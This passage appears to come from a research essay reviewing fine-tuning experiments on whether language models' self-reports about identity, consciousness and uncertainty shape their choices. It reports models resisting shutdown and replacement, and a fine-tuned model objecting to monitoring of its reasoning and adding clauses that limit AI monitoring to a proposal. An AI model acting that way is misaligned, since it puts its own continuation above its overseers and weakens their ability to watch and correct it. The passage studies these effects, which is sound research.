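The original models described a copy as themselves less than 1 percent of the time. In 14 of the 20 cases where the plan would end something the model did not identify with, training made the model more willing to approve the plan, so training did not make the models more protective in general. The version that identified with its weights accepted being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74 percent of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18 percent of the time.

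The pattern is too specific for an overall change in tone or agreeableness to explain. But the definitions were not quite value-neutral, because they specified when "you end", and human writing overwhelmingly treats one's own end as something to avoid. A model could have combined the new definition with that attitude, the way a reader might predict what a character in a story would want.

The choices were also answers to written scenarios. No maintainer deleted any weights, and the models had no way to prevent a deletion. Hao and Ho call the results behavior, but a vote against a hypothetical plan is close to a report of what the model would do.

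### Claims of consciousness

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) separated statements from actions more clearly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the training had not mentioned.

The model's statements changed on many topics. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said it wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same directions but less. There was no clear change in the wish for a physical body or in attitudes to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

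The model's actions changed much less than its statements. In one task, a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, and it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. These were real edits, and they were consistent with the model's new statements. But the model acted on its preferences only when the researchers explicitly invited it to. It kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any. They acknowledge that most of their tests measured what models say.

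Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, looked for effects on ordinary tasks. They rewarded five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" in a human-like way, and trained a second version of each with the rewards reversed. The human-like versions resisted sycophancy better on questions designed to invite it, but were less truthful on another test. Like Wu and colleagues' ratios, this comparison shows that the two trainings had different effects, but it doesn't show which one changed the model more.

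### Does the training show that a report controls a choice?

Fine-tuning can change both what a model says and what it chooses without one causing the other. In Wu and colleagues' abstention test, the training changed how the model talked and whether it answered, but no self-report preceded the choice, and the context contained no statement that the model was incapable. The training experiments therefore show that learning to speak in a certain way can change conduct, but not that speaking that way on a particular occasion does.

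One reply is that similar effects appear when the weights stay the same. Wu and colleagues also put the belief in the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned. They expressed it as a single sentence, a short description of a person, or that description followed by examples. The behavioral effects reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions involved Qwen3 8B on tasks about competence. When Chua and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 that had not been fine-tuned to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further.

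But a prompt of this kind assigns a role. A model told that it is an incapable person may decline questions because such a character would, and "act as if you are conscious" is an explicit instruction. A role can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 different characters to play, the models' self-reports mostly became more consistent across conversations. But for all nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict their behavior in separate conversations, the reports still failed to predict it. Steering can have a similar result. Kocielnik and colleagues showed that steered models described themselves as risk-takers without taking more risks.

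The fine-tuned models may be playing roles too. Chua and colleagues raise this possibility, but they have some evidence against the simplest version, in which the model just takes on a human character. Their model always called itself an AI when asked, and a model they trained to claim to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. Another worry is that the training answers were unlike anything GPT-4.1 would have written, which might have disrupted its usual character whatever the answers said. Chua replied that training on other unfamiliar answers had not noticeably changed the model's behavior, but agreed that more evidence would be useful.

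Wu and colleagues trained each model with a prompt telling it that it was "an ordinary person talking with a counselor". The models still favored the trained belief when this prompt was removed or replaced with one telling them they were helpful assistants, although the overall increase fell to between 44 and 88 percent of its earlier size. The effect of the training therefore did not depend on that role, but a model could still have carried the same character into its work as an assistant.

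I don't think the role objection defeats the claim of control. If "I am unsure" makes a model abstain because it tries to stay in character, the sentence has still caused the abstention. The objection matters more narrowly, because a description in a prompt may work differently from a report the model makes during a conversation. The description is an instruction about how to behave, whereas a report of doubt gives the model, at most, information about itself.

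The experiment on visible answers gives some reason to think that models treat their own words as more than instructions. An answer influenced Gemma when it appeared as Gemma's own but hardly at all when it appeared as another model's. In the task with even numbers, the model usually relied on what it could see for itself instead of the planted wrong answer. A stated doubt might work similarly. A planted "I am unsure" should have little effect on questions the model finds easy if it works as evidence, but should raise abstention even on those questions if it works as an instruction to be cautious.
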